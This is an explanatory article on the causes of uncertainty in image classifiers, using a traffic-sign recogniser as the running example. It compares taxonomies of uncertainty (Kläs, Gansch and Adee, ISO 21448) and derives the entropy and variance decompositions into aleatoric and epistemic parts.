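# Separating the causes of uncertainty in AI models and choosing a response to each

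## What makes an AI model's prediction uncertain, and why does the cause matter?

Predictive uncertainty is the extent to which a model's output for a given input may be wrong. Engineers usually express it as a probability or a range. It has several causes. The model may face a kind of situation that was missing from its training examples or too rare in them to learn well. The input may lack the information needed to settle the answer, as a blurred photograph does. Someone may also have tampered with the input or the training examples to make the model err. Researchers try to tell these causes apart because a remedy for one can be useless against another, and occasionally makes it worse.

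### Learning from labelled examples

A car's camera system might read traffic signs using a model trained only on images from German roads. The model is supervised, meaning it learns from images that people have labeled with the right answer, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs batches of images through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developers then test the model on images they held back from training.

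The best-known public dataset for this task is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *MicronNet* (2018), a paper on a compact sign classifier, reports that the benchmark has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. It lists an accuracy of 98.8% for people and 99.7% for the best network in its comparison. Networks therefore had little left to gain on the benchmark's own test images by 2018, but problems arise with other kinds of images.

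The last layer of such a network produces one raw number per class. A formula called softmax makes each of the 43 numbers positive and divides it by their total, so the scores add up to one. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and engineers call that score the model's confidence.

### When a confidence score can be taken at face value

A score of 80% is only informative if predictions with that score are right about 80% of the time. A model with this property at every score is calibrated. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction made with confidence p has probability p of being correct. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a system that looks for disease in eye scans. Of the scans it scores at 50%, half should turn out to be diseased. A doctor can use the scores to decide that a patient at 30% probably needs further tests and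 a patient at 0.1% probably does not, although the system would label neither as diseased.

Neural networks are not automatically calibrated, meaning their confidence may not match their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as accuracy improved, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling mostly fixed it. The correction divides a network's raw outputs by a single constant, which engineers choose using held-back images. Networks then were typically overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some recent image networks were underconfident on familiar images. For one of them, ConvNeXt, confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average, and temperature scaling cut the gap to 1.6. On badly corrupted images, however, the correction could widen the gap, as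 it did by 3.4 points for another network, EVA.

A model's calibration depends on where its images come from, as well as on the model itself. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. Methods that improved calibration under the changed conditions often worsened it under the original conditions.

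### Why a wrong answer can carry a high score

Rudner and Toner point to two features of classifiers. Training aims at correct labels, so nothing ensures that an answer scored at 99.9% is more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. The scores must also add up to one over a fixed list of classes, which leaves no score for "none of the above". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. It may put 85% on one of the two animals when shown a cactus, and 50% on each when shown a picture with both a cat and a dog in plain view. The even split looks like doubt, although nothing in the picture is unclear.

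Rudner and Toner object to adding an "unknown" label because developers cannot collect examples of everything that might fall under it. A recent road test supports this. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) trained a recogniser on 41 classes of Indian signs photographed at night and ran it on 50,732 frames of road video. Its outputs included "unknown", and it gave that label, with 91% confidence, to a direction board of an unfamiliar format. But it also labelled a large decorative roadside board "direction" with 89% confidence. The board was blue with white text, like a real direction sign.

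The score is still useful on images like those in training, where it often sorts good predictions from bad ones quite well. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), an early success on the German benchmark, reported that its network's wrong answers tended to have very low scores. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods and found an ordinary single network highly competitive at picking out the images on which a model should decline to answer. Several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from outside the training data. Whether the score is good enough therefore depends on the cause of the uncertainty.

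### Four signs at 60%

Suppose the German recogniser meets four signs and returns a confidence of 60% for each.

The first sign, on an American road, is a yellow diamond that warns of a stop sign ahead. In Germany, warning signs are triangles with a red border and a yellow diamond marks a priority road, so the recogniser classifies the sign as "priority road", nearly the opposite of its actual meaning. This is an unseen scenario, because the training data contained nothing like the sign.

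The second is a German speed limit sign at dusk, partly covered with snow, that a person could still read. It is an under-represented case because the training set has only a handful of such images. Whole classes of sign can also be under-represented. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) shows that the classes in the German benchmark have very unequal numbers of images.

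The third sign is an example of degraded input. Water on the lens has smeared the digits, and nobody could tell from the image whether the limit is 30 or 80. The fourth is an example of deliberate manipulation. Someone has put stickers on a stop sign, chosen so that a network will read it as a speed limit. The 60% is partly the attacker's doing, because a better-chosen pattern might have produced 99%. Fakour and colleagues note that softmax scores don't reliably protect against such inputs.

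Better calibration would not separate these cases. Suppose three quarters of the images scoring 60% are blurred German signs, which the recogniser gets right 80% of the time. The other quarter are foreign signs that match none of its 43 classes, so it always gets them wrong. Overall, 60% of the answers are right, which makes the recogniser perfectly calibrated at that score, but the score is too low for the German signs and too high for the foreign ones.

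### Noise, ignorance and the edge of the training data

The oldest distinction among these causes is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Given the available inputs, aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) remains no matter how much training data the developers add, as with the smeared digits. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The snowy sign and the American sign are examples. The stickers don't fit either description well.

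Aleatoric uncertainty depends on which inputs are available. Fakour and colleagues show how a second measurement can separate two classes that overlapped on the first, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. But it also creates regions where the model has no examples, which raises epistemic uncertainty. For example, adding an infrared camera to the car may reveal whether the smeared sign reads 30 or 80, but the car's makers then need infrared images of every sign.

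One common way to look for epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Suppose five recognisers each give the smeared sign about 60% for "30" and 40% for "80". Their matching scores indicate that the image is ambiguous. For the American diamond, three give "priority road" nearly 100% and two give something else nearly 100%. The average score for the top answer is again about 60%, but the uncertainty now appears as disagreement between the models. Formulas can split the total uncertainty into these two parts. A known weakness, which Rudner and Toner point out, is that all the models may give the same wrong answer, and their agreement then looks like knowledge.

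A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training data came from, including how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from that distribution. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then encounters snow in Boston. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) treats separately the case of a network that classifies cats and dogs but receives a picture of a bird. The camera has worked properly and the picture is clear, but classifying birds is not part of the network's task.

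The operational design domain, by contrast, is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists limits on weather, geography and time of day among these conditions. The stated domain may differ from the training distribution. For example, a manufacturer may include German roads in winter in the domain even though its training set contains almost no examples of snow.

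### What each sign calls for

Before release, developers have months to gather images, retrain the model, change the sensors or narrow the operational design domain. On the road, the car's system has seconds at most and can only choose among behaviours the developers have already prepared. One of these is a fallback, the safer behaviour the system switches to when it should not rely on the model.

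| Sign | Before release | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| American diamond (unseen) | Add American signs and their classes, or exclude American roads from the domain | Detect that the sign is unfamiliar, disregard the label, fall back |
| Snowy sign at dusk (under-represented) | Collect and label more such images; test on them separately | Drive more cautiously; store the image for later labelling |
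| Wet lens (degraded) | Add a different sensor or a lens cleaner | Wait for a clearer frame; consult another sensor or a map |
| Stickers (manipulated) | Harden the model against such alterations | Check the label against a map; report the sign |

A remedy for one cause of uncertainty often works poorly for another. Thousands more photographs taken through wet lenses will not restore digits that the water has hidden, and ordinary photographs of stop signs do little against an attacker who searches for a pattern that still fools the model. Voting over successive frames can help with one cause and do harm with another. The recogniser of Mishra and colleagues locks a label once it has appeared in at least three of the last five observations with an average confidence above 60%. In dense traffic this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, because blur and glare come and go while the sign stays the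 same. But the decorative board looks like a direction sign in every frame, and stickers also persist from frame to frame. The board's false label, at 89% confidence, would lock, and a competing label would then need to average more than 94% to replace it.

The same test gives a rough idea of how much the causes differ in effect. Accuracy, with missed signs counted as errors, was 75% in dense traffic, 69% in rain, 62% on unlit rural roads and 37% on footage with unfamiliar signs. In the dark, the main weakness was finding signs at all, so Mishra and colleagues recommend improving the detector. They suggest more varied training images for familiar signs in unusual shapes or materials, and, for signs outside the 41 classes, a mechanism that rejects them when the system is in use.

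A much larger benchmark shows smaller gaps. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, tested a standard network, ResNet50, on more than a million sign images. It scored 92.6% overall, 83.8% on the rarest classes and 87.7% on tiny, unclear images. When they left a dataset and its region out of training and then tested the network on that dataset, it averaged 89.0%. This last figure overstates how well a recogniser like the German one would do in a new region, because the network had still learned from many other countries.

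Slowing down whenever the score is as low as 60%, without diagnosing the cause, is a reasonable stopgap and would suit all four signs. But it does nothing about the board at 89%, and a car that brakes at every smeared speed limit sign will be a nuisance in the rain and perhaps a hazard to the traffic behind it. Some designs already report part of the cause. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system for more than 60 countries that outputs, along with the sign, whether something blocks it and whether it is readable. These attributes help identify degraded inputs, but they would not reveal a foreign sign in clear view or a well-made forgery.

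European law also distinguishes between work done during development and responses made on the road. The European Commission's regulation requires manufacturers to validate a system before approval, and it defines a "control strategy" for difficult conditions in use, which may be a temporary speed limit or a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. It also provides for in-service monitoring, which collects evidence about safety in the field. With these records, developers can take the time the car did not have to examine a stored image and establish whether snow, water or stickers caused the uncertainty. They can then decide whether to gather images, change the hardware or harden the model.

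## Which classifications link causes of uncertainty to responses?

Developers who examine a stored image of a doubtful sign need a list of possible causes, preferably one that also suggests a remedy. Researchers and standards bodies have drawn up several lists. One classifies the conditions in which a model runs, another the gaps in its developers' knowledge, and another the situations a car may meet. The same sign can therefore be classified quite differently depending on the list, and one list may omit a remedy that another makes obvious.

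### Three layers around a model

The most practical classification is a 2018 proposal by two software engineering researchers, Kläs and Vollmer. They divide a model's uncertainty into three onion-like layers and tie each layer to something engineers can measure. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes the measurements.

Model fit, at the centre, is the uncertainty that remains when a model receives good inputs of the kind it was built for. Engineers estimate it from the error rate on held-back test images, often with a confidence interval because a test set is only a sample. Part of the error, called bias, comes from using a model too simple for the task. Another part, called variance, comes from which training images the model happened to receive. The rest is irreducible. More training images reduce variance. A more complex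 model reduces bias but increases variance, so developers have to balance the two.

Data quality is the extra uncertainty from poor inputs, such as low-resolution or badly lit images. Kläs defines it as the gap between the uncertainty that model fit explains and the uncertainty engineers observe in a test. To measure it, engineers have to record the conditions along with each image. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) call this layer "input quality" in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, and suggest detecting rain with a sensor or a second network. A program then groups test images with similar conditions and counts the wrong answers in each group. An "uncertainty wrapper", a component around the model, uses these counts to estimate how likely the current answer is to be wrong.

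Kläs gives a good reason for doing this outside the recogniser. Knowing that an image has a low resolution does not help a network decide which sign it shows, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is very useful for judging how far to trust the answer. This is difficult in practice because images with a particular defect are rare in a representative sample, and developers may have to produce artificial ones.

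The outermost layer, scope compliance, concerns whether the model is working in the setting it was built and tested for. Kläs gives the example of a recogniser tested on German traffic signs but used on American roads. A GPS receiver can detect this, and engineers can monitor other known limits in the same way. For limits that nobody listed, he suggests novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the earlier ones. The setting can also change over time. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a recogniser tested on the 2016 signs became partly out of date.

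A made-up example shows what each layer adds. Suppose the recogniser is wrong on 1% of clean images and 6% of images taken in heavy rain. The car is driving through heavy rain near a border, and there is a 10% chance that it has crossed into a country whose signs the recogniser never learned. To be safe, the engineers assume that every answer there is wrong. The current answer therefore has a 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% chance of being right. Of the remaining 15.4 percentage points of uncertainty, model fit accounts for 1, data quality for 5 and scope compliance for 9.4. Retraining the network on more clean images could remove at most one point, whereas a more accurate position reading could remove most of the total.

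### Two planets, and then a third

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), who work at the car parts supplier Bosch, warn that a self-driving car can be dangerous even if no part has broken, because nobody can write a complete specification of what it should do in traffic. They trace this to missing knowledge, which they classify by what is wrong with the developers' models rather than by the inputs. "Model" here includes equations, diagrams and engineers' assumptions about the road as well as trained networks.

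Gansch and Adee illustrate their types with a universe that contains only two planets. Newton's laws provide one model of it. From the planets' positions and velocities at one moment, an astronomer can calculate every later position. Another model comes from observing the planets many times and recording how often each appears in a given region. This model gives only probabilities, so a planet's position at a particular moment remains uncertain however good the records are. Gansch and Adee call this aleatory uncertainty (an older form of "aleatoric") and stress that it is irreducible only for the chosen model.

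Epistemic uncertainty arises when the astronomer's model is right in outline but inexact. Real planets are lumpy, so a calculation that treats them as points will be slightly off, and frequencies based on a few observations will differ from the true ones. The astronomer knows about these gaps and can narrow them with more measurements. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, such as a third planet that nobody knew of, which disturbs the orbits and makes both models fail. Better measurements of the two known planets will not repair the models until somebody adds the third. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they associate epistemic uncertainty with a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty with its correctness, and they suggest surprise as a sign of ontological uncertainty.

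To these types they add four means of coping, which they adapt from an established classification of ways to handle faults in computer systems:

- **Prevention** avoids the uncertainty, for example by keeping the design simple or narrowing the operational design domain.
- **Removal** finds and reduces it, either during development, through safety analysis, or during use, by observing vehicles in the field.
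- **Tolerance** lets the system live with it, through redundant sensors or components that report their own uncertainty.
- **Forecasting** estimates how much is left and how often it will matter, which developers need to know before they decide on a release.

Gansch and Adee would try prevention first, since it makes further measures unnecessary. They think tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because developers build the tolerance mechanism before release, using only what they know by then. A backup sensor helps against a failure that somebody foresaw, or one that happens to resemble it. Removal during use does not have this limit, because field observation can reveal the third planet after release, and the developers can then extend their model.

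One of their examples shows how the remedies differ. A camera system classifies objects as cars or pedestrians, and its developers guess that 60% of the objects it meets will be cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% unknown objects. In their table of assumed probabilities, the system reports nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. Unknown objects would therefore cause nearly two thirds of the cases in which the camera reports nothing, although they are only a tenth of the total. More test drives among cars and pedestrians would make the 4.5% estimate more precise, but to deal with the unknown objects, the developers need to identify them and add them to the model.

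The preference for removal during use is reasonable, but it protects later cars, not the one that encounters the surprise. Gansch and Adee also write that a system needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about tolerance. A car probably needs both a general-purpose safe behaviour, such as slowing down, for surprises it notices and a way of reporting the rest.

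The 10% is also a problem, because developers who reserve a probability for "something else" already know that they have a gap. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars. If the developers had not thought of adding an unknown object, nothing in their table would have shown that it was missing.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

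Car makers are more likely to meet this problem in ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles on the "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers danger that arises without any malfunction, from the limited performance of sensors and algorithms or from misuse that developers could have foreseen. It therefore applies to a recogniser that misreads a snowy sign, because nothing in the car has broken. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explained the difference between the standards while ISO 21448 was still in preparation.

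The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether the developers have identified them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Improve the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, but worth finding | Search through varied simulation, long test drives and field data |

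Each hazardous scenario the search finds becomes a known one, which the developers can then work on. No search can show that it has found them all, so the developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

The unknown hazardous scenarios differ slightly from ontological uncertainty, although people often call them "unknown unknowns", the phrase Gansch and Adee use for ontological uncertainty. Suppose the developers have tested low sun, fog and dirty signs separately but never thought of all three together. The combination is an unknown scenario under the standard, even though the developers' picture of the world includes each condition. Ontological uncertainty would require something missing from that picture. The distinction matters for the search because a simulator can produce thousands of new combinations of fog and sun, but not an object that nobody programmed into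 it.

The standard also uses "unknown" to mean unknown to the developers, not to the trained model. American signs, for example, are unknown to the German recogniser but not to its developers.

### Which responses researchers pair with which types

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) examines how far research follows such schemes by surveying 186 studies of systems in which software controls physical machinery, such as cars, drones and power grids. It sorts the uncertainty into 16 types, and a study can count under several. The most common type, with 89 studies, is uncertainty about safety and specifications, meaning doubt about whether the evidence shows the system to be safe. This is more a consequence than a cause. Uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about models come next, with 53 studies each. Attacks appear in 39 studies, and problems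 with data, including inputs unlike the training data, in only 24.

Some types of uncertainty have a customary response. For uncertainty about how a machine will move or react, it is robust or adaptive control, which uses a controller that still works acceptably when the machine's behavior differs from the equations used to model it. In a count of the papers listed in the survey, this response appears in 20 of the 48 studies of such uncertainty, compared with 17 of the other 138. Scenario-based testing is less strongly linked to environmental uncertainty, appearing in 15 of the 53 studies of it and 20 of the other 133. Khan and colleagues also find that researchers tend to respond to attacks with resilience mechanisms, such as filtering manipulated data, and to doubts about safety with formal verification and monitoring.

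The links between causes and responses are weakest where trained models need them most. Khan and colleagues found mostly general advice, such as "improve generalization" or "expand testing", for data unlike the training data and for systems that worked in simulation but must now work on the road. They want measurable criteria for when evidence from a simulator still applies, and monitoring after release. Only ten studies cover fault tolerance and runtime assurance, which includes switching to a simpler and more trustworthy controller, while 72 cover optimisation and the management of resources such as computing time.

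None of the survey's groups of responses consists simply of collecting more training data, the textbook remedy for epistemic uncertainty. This is probably mainly because Khan and colleagues concentrated on software engineering and related journals, and two journals supplied more than half of the studies. The survey also counts publications, so its figures may not reflect what manufacturers do.

### Four signs, four schemes

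The four signs from the German recogniser's road trip fit into these schemes as follows.

| Sign | Three layers | Gansch and Adee | ISO 21448 | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American diamond (unseen) | Scope compliance | Ontological or epistemic, depending on the definition | Known, hazardous | Data and distribution |
| Snowy sign at dusk (under-represented) | Model fit and data quality; also scope compliance if the tests left out winter | Epistemic | Known, hazardous | Data and distribution; environment |
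| Wet lens (degraded) | Data quality | Aleatory, for this camera | Known, hazardous | Observability (noisy or incomplete measurements) |
| Stickers (manipulated) | No clear place | No clear place | Outside the standard | Cyber, adversarial and security |

The entries in the ISO column are all the same because a scenario must already be known before anyone can list it in a table. The standard's division between known and unknown scenarios gives developers a reason to keep searching for unknown ones, but it does not help them distinguish snow from water.

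The schemes disagree most about the American diamond. Under the three layers it is about the easiest case, because GPS shows which country the car is in. Gansch and Adee's camera example would make it the hardest, since they count every object missing from the classifier's list as ontological uncertainty. But they also describe ontological uncertainty as not knowing that one does not know, and a German developer knows that American signs look different. On that description the diamond is a known gap, which the manufacturer handles through prevention by excluding American roads. The decorative blue board that Mishra and colleagues' recogniser labelled "direction" is a better example of ontological uncertainty. Few developers would think of such a board before a camera recorded one, and GPS would give no warning of it.

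The snowy sign is a different problem because it belongs in several layers at once. Snow hides part of the sign, which is a data quality problem, and the network has seen few such signs, which is a model fit problem. A developer who considers only data quality might buy a better camera when the network needed better training images. A simple check is to show the stored image to several people. If they can read the sign, the image contained enough information and the network failed to use it.

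The layers do not correspond neatly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty either. More images would remove only some of the errors in the model-fit layer, so a team that has measured a large model-fit error still does not know whether to collect more images.

The stickers fit these classifications worst. The image is sharp, the lens is dry and the car is in Germany, so neither a rain sensor nor GPS gives a warning. Gansch and Adee do not discuss attacks. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, excludes cybersecurity. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate attacks, and car makers have a separate standard for them, ISO/SAE 21434. The survey does have a category for attacks, partly because many of the studies it covers concern power grids and communication networks, where false data is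 a familiar threat.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variation that remains in the true answer once the input is given, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Under these definitions, the uncertainty caused by the stickers is epistemic, because a person can still see that the altered sign is a stop sign, so the true answer doesn't vary. But classifying it as epistemic suggests collecting more ordinary images, which is the wrong remedy for an attack.

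### A boundary that depends on the modeller

Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on who is trying to reduce it and what tools they have. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller sees none. Two competent engineers could therefore classify the uncertainty about the smeared speed limit sign differently without either making a mistake, if one has only the existing camera and the other could add an infrared one.

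Gruber and colleagues make the same point with a die. If an observer measures nothing about the throw, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric. If the observer could measure the die's starting position and every movement, physics would determine the result and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. They conclude that one can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty only relative to a particular model and its data. In Gansch and Adee's planet example, the aleatoric uncertainty also disappears when the astronomer replaces the table of frequencies with Newton's laws.

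Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two types often occur together in engineering. Their example is the wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves with more records.

This objection defeats the idea that each doubtful image has one true type to be measured. It is a weaker objection to the schemes as practical tools, which need only help people choose what to do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves call the distinction useful from a pragmatic standpoint. Gruber and colleagues cite some experimental support from active learning, in which a program picks the examples that people should label next. Picking examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the models more than picking at random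 or by total uncertainty, and adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. The boundary between the two types was clear enough to use in those experiments because the choice of model was already fixed and labelling was the only available action.

The defence is weaker when one team passes a label to another. A software team that cannot change the hardware may reasonably label the wet lens "aleatoric" and plan for a fallback. But if the team that buys the cameras takes this to mean that the uncertainty can never be reduced, it may never consider a lens wiper. The label "irreducible with the present camera" would be safer.

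Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on the time available. More winter images can reduce the uncertainty about the snowy sign by next year, but not in the two seconds before the car passes it.

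## How can predictive uncertainty be split mathematically?

The classifications so far rely on people to examine an image and decide why it was hard to read. A car's software must instead use numbers it can calculate while driving, mostly from its models' outputs. The standard method splits the uncertainty in those outputs into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and other proposals add a term for how unfamiliar the input is.

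### The entropy split

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. If a model gives probability p(y) to each class y, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all classes and the unit is the bit. A prediction that puts everything on one class has an entropy of 0. An even split between two classes has 1 bit, and an even spread over the German recogniser's 43 classes has 5.4 bits.

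The entropy of a single prediction does not show why the model is uncertain. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a coin toss, where 50/50 is the best possible prediction no matter how much data the model has seen. A model with too little data may also predict 50/50.

An ensemble can help to separate the two cases. Suppose it has n members with predictions p₁ to pₙ, and let q be their average. The total uncertainty is the entropy of q. Because q(y) is the average of the pᵢ(y), the total is also an average over the members:

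H(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ [−Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ q(y)]

The quantity in brackets is a cross-entropy. It equals the member's own entropy, H(pᵢ), plus a penalty for using q in place of pᵢ. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(pᵢ‖q) = Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ [pᵢ(y)/q(y)], which is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Therefore

H(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖q)

The first term is the aleatoric part. Each member has fixed parameters, so its entropy includes no uncertainty about what the parameters should be. The second term is the members' disagreement, which serves as the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the average number of bits the correct label would provide about which member is right. This is zero when the members agree.

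*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) traces this use of mutual information to Houlsby and colleagues. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives the split for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their parameters instead of fixed values. An ensemble approximates that distribution with a few trained networks.

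Two members and two classes are enough to show how the split works.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 90/10 and 50/50 | 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the second row, each member's entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644, or about 0.08 bits. The average prediction is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.92 bits. For the five recognisers from the German car, total uncertainty is about 0.97 bits on both the smeared sign and the American diamond. It is all aleatoric on the smeared sign, where they agree on 60/40, and nearly all epistemic on the diamond, where they split three to two.

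The results also depend on how engineers use the ensemble. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) defines the aleatoric part as the uncertainty of the predicting model, and the epistemic part as the extra uncertainty from using that model instead of the true one. Nobody knows the true model, so engineers have to approximate it. Three choices of predicting model and three ways to approximate the true one give nine measures, including the standard split.

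For the members at 99/1 and 1/99, the standard split gives 0.92 epistemic bits. If engineers use the average prediction both as the predicting model and as the stand-in for the truth, the epistemic part is zero and the whole bit counts as aleatoric. If they instead compare each member with every member, the epistemic part is 3.25 bits, even though two classes allow at most one bit of entropy. A threshold such as "fall back above half a bit" is therefore meaningless unless the engineers also state which formula they used.

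### Splitting a variance

Many models predict a quantity rather than a class. The car might have a second ensemble that estimates the distance to a sign. Each member gives a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². Depeweg and colleagues derived a split for this case as well, using the law of total variance.

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For a single member, the average of the square is σᵢ² + μᵢ². If μ is the average of the members' means, the ensemble's total variance is

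average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ² = average of σᵢ² + [average of μᵢ² − μ²]

The first term on the right is the average noise the members predict, which is the aleatoric part. The bracketed term is the variance of their means, which is the epistemic part.

Suppose one member estimates 35 metres and the other 45, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The aleatoric part is 1 square metre, the epistemic part is 25 and the total is 26. Two members that both estimate 40 metres with a standard deviation of 5.1 metres have almost the same total, but all of it is aleatoric. Taking square roots converts these figures to metres, but the parts (1 and 5) then no longer add up to the total (about 5.1).

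Entropy works less well for continuous quantities because, as Schweighofer and colleagues note, it can take any value from minus to plus infinity and depends on the units. Measuring the distance in centimetres instead of metres adds 6.6 bits to both the total and the aleatoric part, but their difference stays the same.

Unlike entropy, variance requires classes that stand for numbers, so it cannot describe doubt between "stop" and "priority road". Either measure works for speed limits. An even split between limits of 30 and 50 has the same entropy as an even split between 30 and 130, 1 bit, but the variance is 100 for the first and 2,500 for the second. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) criticise entropy for ignoring the order of classes that have one, such as credit ratings. Variance takes account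 of the order, but it also assumes known distances between neighbouring classes, which few rating scales have.

### A term for the input itself

Neither split includes a term for how common the input was in training. Engineers often treat disagreement as a sign that data were scarce, and this was true in one test by Depeweg and colleagues. They sampled 750 points, densely in some parts of the range and sparsely in others, and the epistemic part was high where there were few points.

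The result was different in a simulation called wet-chicken, in which an agent moves around a square. The agent bounces off the bottom edge, but if it crosses the top edge, it lands back at the bottom. After 7,500 random moves, data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in the top right. The jump from top to bottom is harder to learn than a bounce, so the model needed more examples of it.

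Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, give scarcity its own term. Let X and Y be the training images and their labels, and let x∗ and y∗ be a new image and its label. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of two things together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Hence

p(x∗, y∗ | X, Y) = p(x∗ | X) · p(y∗ | x∗, X, Y)

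Brando and colleagues condition the first factor only on X because it describes images without regard to labels. The second factor does not yet mention a model. To introduce one, they consider every candidate model M and add up the results, weighting each model by its probability:

p(x∗, y∗ | X, Y) = p(x∗ | X) · ∫ p(M | x∗, X, Y) · p(y∗ | x∗, X, Y, M) dM

The first factor represents domain uncertainty. It is small when the new image is unlike the training images, regardless of what the image shows or which model processes it.

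The factor p(M | x∗, X, Y) represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the weight of a particular model in the light of the training data. A weight by itself is not a doubt about the answer, so what engineers actually measure is how far the well-supported models differ in their answers. The last factor represents aleatoric uncertainty, the range of possible answers once the model is fixed. It covers hidden digits and missing measurements. (An unclear request to a language model raises a related problem.)

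The integral is the ensemble's average prediction, q, except that each model has its own weight. The three-part formula therefore multiplies this average, which the entropy split decomposes, by a domain factor. The entropy split is still necessary, because the average alone cannot distinguish the smeared sign from the American diamond.

Brando and colleagues illustrate the terms with a plot of data points with one input and one output. Few points have inputs between 0.2 and 0.4, so domain uncertainty is high there. The networks in their ensemble still make similar predictions in that range because the points on either side make the shape of the curve clear. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the outputs in the data vary widely, which is aleatoric uncertainty, but the networks still predict similar medians. The researchers caution that this pattern may change with many input variables, and that predictions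 are not guaranteed to differ more where data are sparse.

The sparse stretch of the plot is like half-shade for a recogniser trained mostly on images of a sign in bright sun or deep shade. The recogniser's answer there may well be right, in which case an alarm based on the domain factor alone would be unnecessary. But an ensemble would give no warning if the curve behaved unexpectedly in the gap.

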